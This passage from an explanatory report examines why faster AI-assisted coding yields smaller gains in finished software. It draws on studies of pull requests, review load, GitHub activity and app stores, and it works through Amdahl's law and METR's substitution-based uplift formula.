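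The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have been splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they might when a company sets a target for pull requests. The number of new features and bug fixes also grew faster than the total, and longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks are good evidence that developers were producing more code, though He and colleagues note that they don't show what the code was worth.

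Gains also depended on the age of the code. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. That fits METR's first trial, which took place on mature projects, but not its second. The second trial's new recruits came from a more varied set of projects, including younger ones, yet their estimated speed-up was smaller than the returning developers'. The confidence intervals were wide, so the difference could be chance.

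Spending on AI grew far faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the cost of Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. At those rates, spending doubles every two months and output doubles every year. Some of the increase in spending came from developers who had just started using Claude Code, but the gap is still a reason not to treat growth in AI use as growth in productivity. Similarly, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a single month, but that doesn't mean the researcher's output grew by 62%.

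### Where the extra code piled up

The company's developers were soon writing code faster than their colleagues could review it. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company responded by handing much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

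The extra code didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. If less careful review causes problems that appear only after a year or two, fixing them may take up some of the time the company saved.

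The gains shrink further between merged code and finished products. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared those who used AI tools with those who didn't.

| Measure | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Coding activity, with tools that complete lines of code | 40% |
| Coding activity, adding agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
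| Coding activity, adding agents that work independently | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

It is fairer to compare the 30% increase in releases with the 140% than with the 180%. Agents that work independently can't release software themselves, so the estimate for releases doesn't cover them. Even by the fairer comparison, developers wrote 2.4 times as much code but released only 1.3 times as much software.

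In four popular app stores, the number of new apps has risen since early 2025, but downloads and user reviews haven't risen to match. Most of the additional apps seem to have few or no users. This could mean that the apps aren't very good, or that people have limited time for new ones. If the number of apps doubled and total downloads stayed the same, the average app would get half as many downloads, even if every app were excellent.

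### The bottleneck formula

The reason faster coding adds so little to the final output is that coding is only part of the work. If coding takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them for coding. If coding becomes five times as fast, it takes 8 hours. The other 60 hours don't change, so the project takes 68 hours and the speed-up is 100/68, or 1.47x. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1.67x.

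The GitHub figures fit this example closely. If s is 2.4 and the total speed-up is 1.3x, f is 40%. This doesn't prove that coding is 40% of the work of releasing software, because developers may also have written code they never meant to release. But an ordinary division of labour between coding and other work is enough to explain the small rise in releases.

The formula also bears on the rate of progress. In the next table, coding speed doubles every year.

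| Year | Coding speed | Total speed-up if coding is 40% of the work | Total speed-up if coding is 80% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1.00x | 1.00x |
| 1 | 2x | 1.25x | 1.67x |
| 2 | 4x | 1.43x | 2.50x |
| 3 | 8x | 1.54x | 3.33x |
| 4 | 16x | 1.60x | 4.00x |
| 5 | 32x | 1.63x | 4.44x |

Coding speed grows exponentially, but the total speed-up levels off, so growth in output can slow even if AI keeps improving at the same pace. A benchmark could therefore measure the growth of coding ability perfectly and still be a poor guide to the growth of finished work.

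The same reasoning applies to research, where coding is often a smaller share of the work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. Liao and colleagues warn that gains in some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. A bottleneck could also explain why Anthropic's staff report productivity gains so much larger than the speed-up in model development that METR estimates.

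### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that people do the same work as before, only with faster coding, but in practice they change what they do. A researcher who can write an experiment in ten minutes may try twenty ideas rather than spend a week deciding which one is best. The extra experiments partly replace the thinking that would otherwise have limited the pace of the research.

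METR (2026) allows for this with a more general formula for the uplift U of a researcher:

U = [f × s^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here f and s mean the same as before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more code can replace other work. If σ is 0, every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to the bottleneck formula. If σ is 1, the formula divides by zero, but its limit is U = s^f. The table uses the earlier example, in which coding is 40% of the work and becomes five times as fast.

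| σ | Uplift | Share of time spent on coding afterwards | Uplift if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47x | 12% | 1.67x |
| 0.5 | 1.65x | 23% | 2.78x |
| 1 | 1.90x | 40% | No limit |
| 2 | 2.60x | 77% | No limit |

The same tool gives an uplift of 1.47x or 2.60x depending on σ. At high values, researchers spend more time on coding because it has become so productive. METR says it doesn't know which value is right for AI research and tests a range. The last column matters most for forecasts because it shows whether the gains in output from faster coding reach a limit or can keep growing.

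Companies can also speed up the remaining steps. Suppose review takes 20 of the 60 hours that AI didn't speed up, and automated tools halve that time. The project then takes 58 hours, a speed-up of 1.72x, which is more than faster coding alone could achieve. The company that He and colleagues studied did something like this when it moved review to AI.

On the other hand, the formula overstates the gain if faster coding makes the other steps slower. If those 20 hours of review grew by 20%, the total speed-up would fall from 1.47x to 1.39x, and if they doubled, it would fall to 1.14x. People may also have to repair code that passed review, sometimes years later, and measurements that end when the code is merged don't include those hours. So the formula is a useful first estimate for the months after a new tool arrives, but a poor forecast for a company that has had years to reorganize around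 it.

### Slow adoption

Malo and colleagues compared indicators of how much software people build with indicators of how much they use and buy. In the first quarter of 2026, developers sent 80% more code updates to GitHub than a year earlier. Annual growth had previously averaged 15%. In September 2026, a search found 16.46 million public code changes credited to an AI tool, almost 20 times as many as a year before. Developers don't have to credit AI tools, so part of the increase may come from changes in how often they do.

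US investment figures do not show companies replacing commercial software with their own. Ready-made packages rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, however, 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents.

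Both can be true, partly because the national accounts value software that a firm builds for itself by what the firm pays its developers. If ten developers with AI produce twice as much software for the same salaries, the recorded investment doesn't change. The figures also end in 2025, and a company that builds a replacement may still have to wait for its old contract to run out.

A finished program also has to become reliable before many people will depend on it. The Craft suite, a set of open-source replacements for programs such as Photoshop and Excel, grew to 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public development, and AI tools received credit for at least 61% of the changes. But its developers rate the typical application as 50% ready for real work. Almost no businesses have given up Photoshop for it, so counting lines of code or projects would greatly overstate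 its practical effect.

Economists saw a similar delay with earlier computers. According to He and colleagues, firms invested heavily in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only after they had also reorganized their work and trained their staff. This precedent makes it plausible that the gains from AI will come late, but it doesn't show that they will come, because technologies that turn out to be useless also have no visible gains at first.

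Because of these delays, output is weak evidence of how capable AI is or how fast it is improving. Suppose AI doubles the output of everyone who uses it, and 20% of workers do. Total output is then 1.2 times what it would be without AI. It would rise to 1.8 times if 80% of workers used the same AI, or if the share stayed at 20% and a better model multiplied users' output by five. The total alone therefore doesn't show whether AI improved or more people used it. Researchers also need to know who uses which model and for how long. METR had this information in its November pilot because it assigned the models itself.
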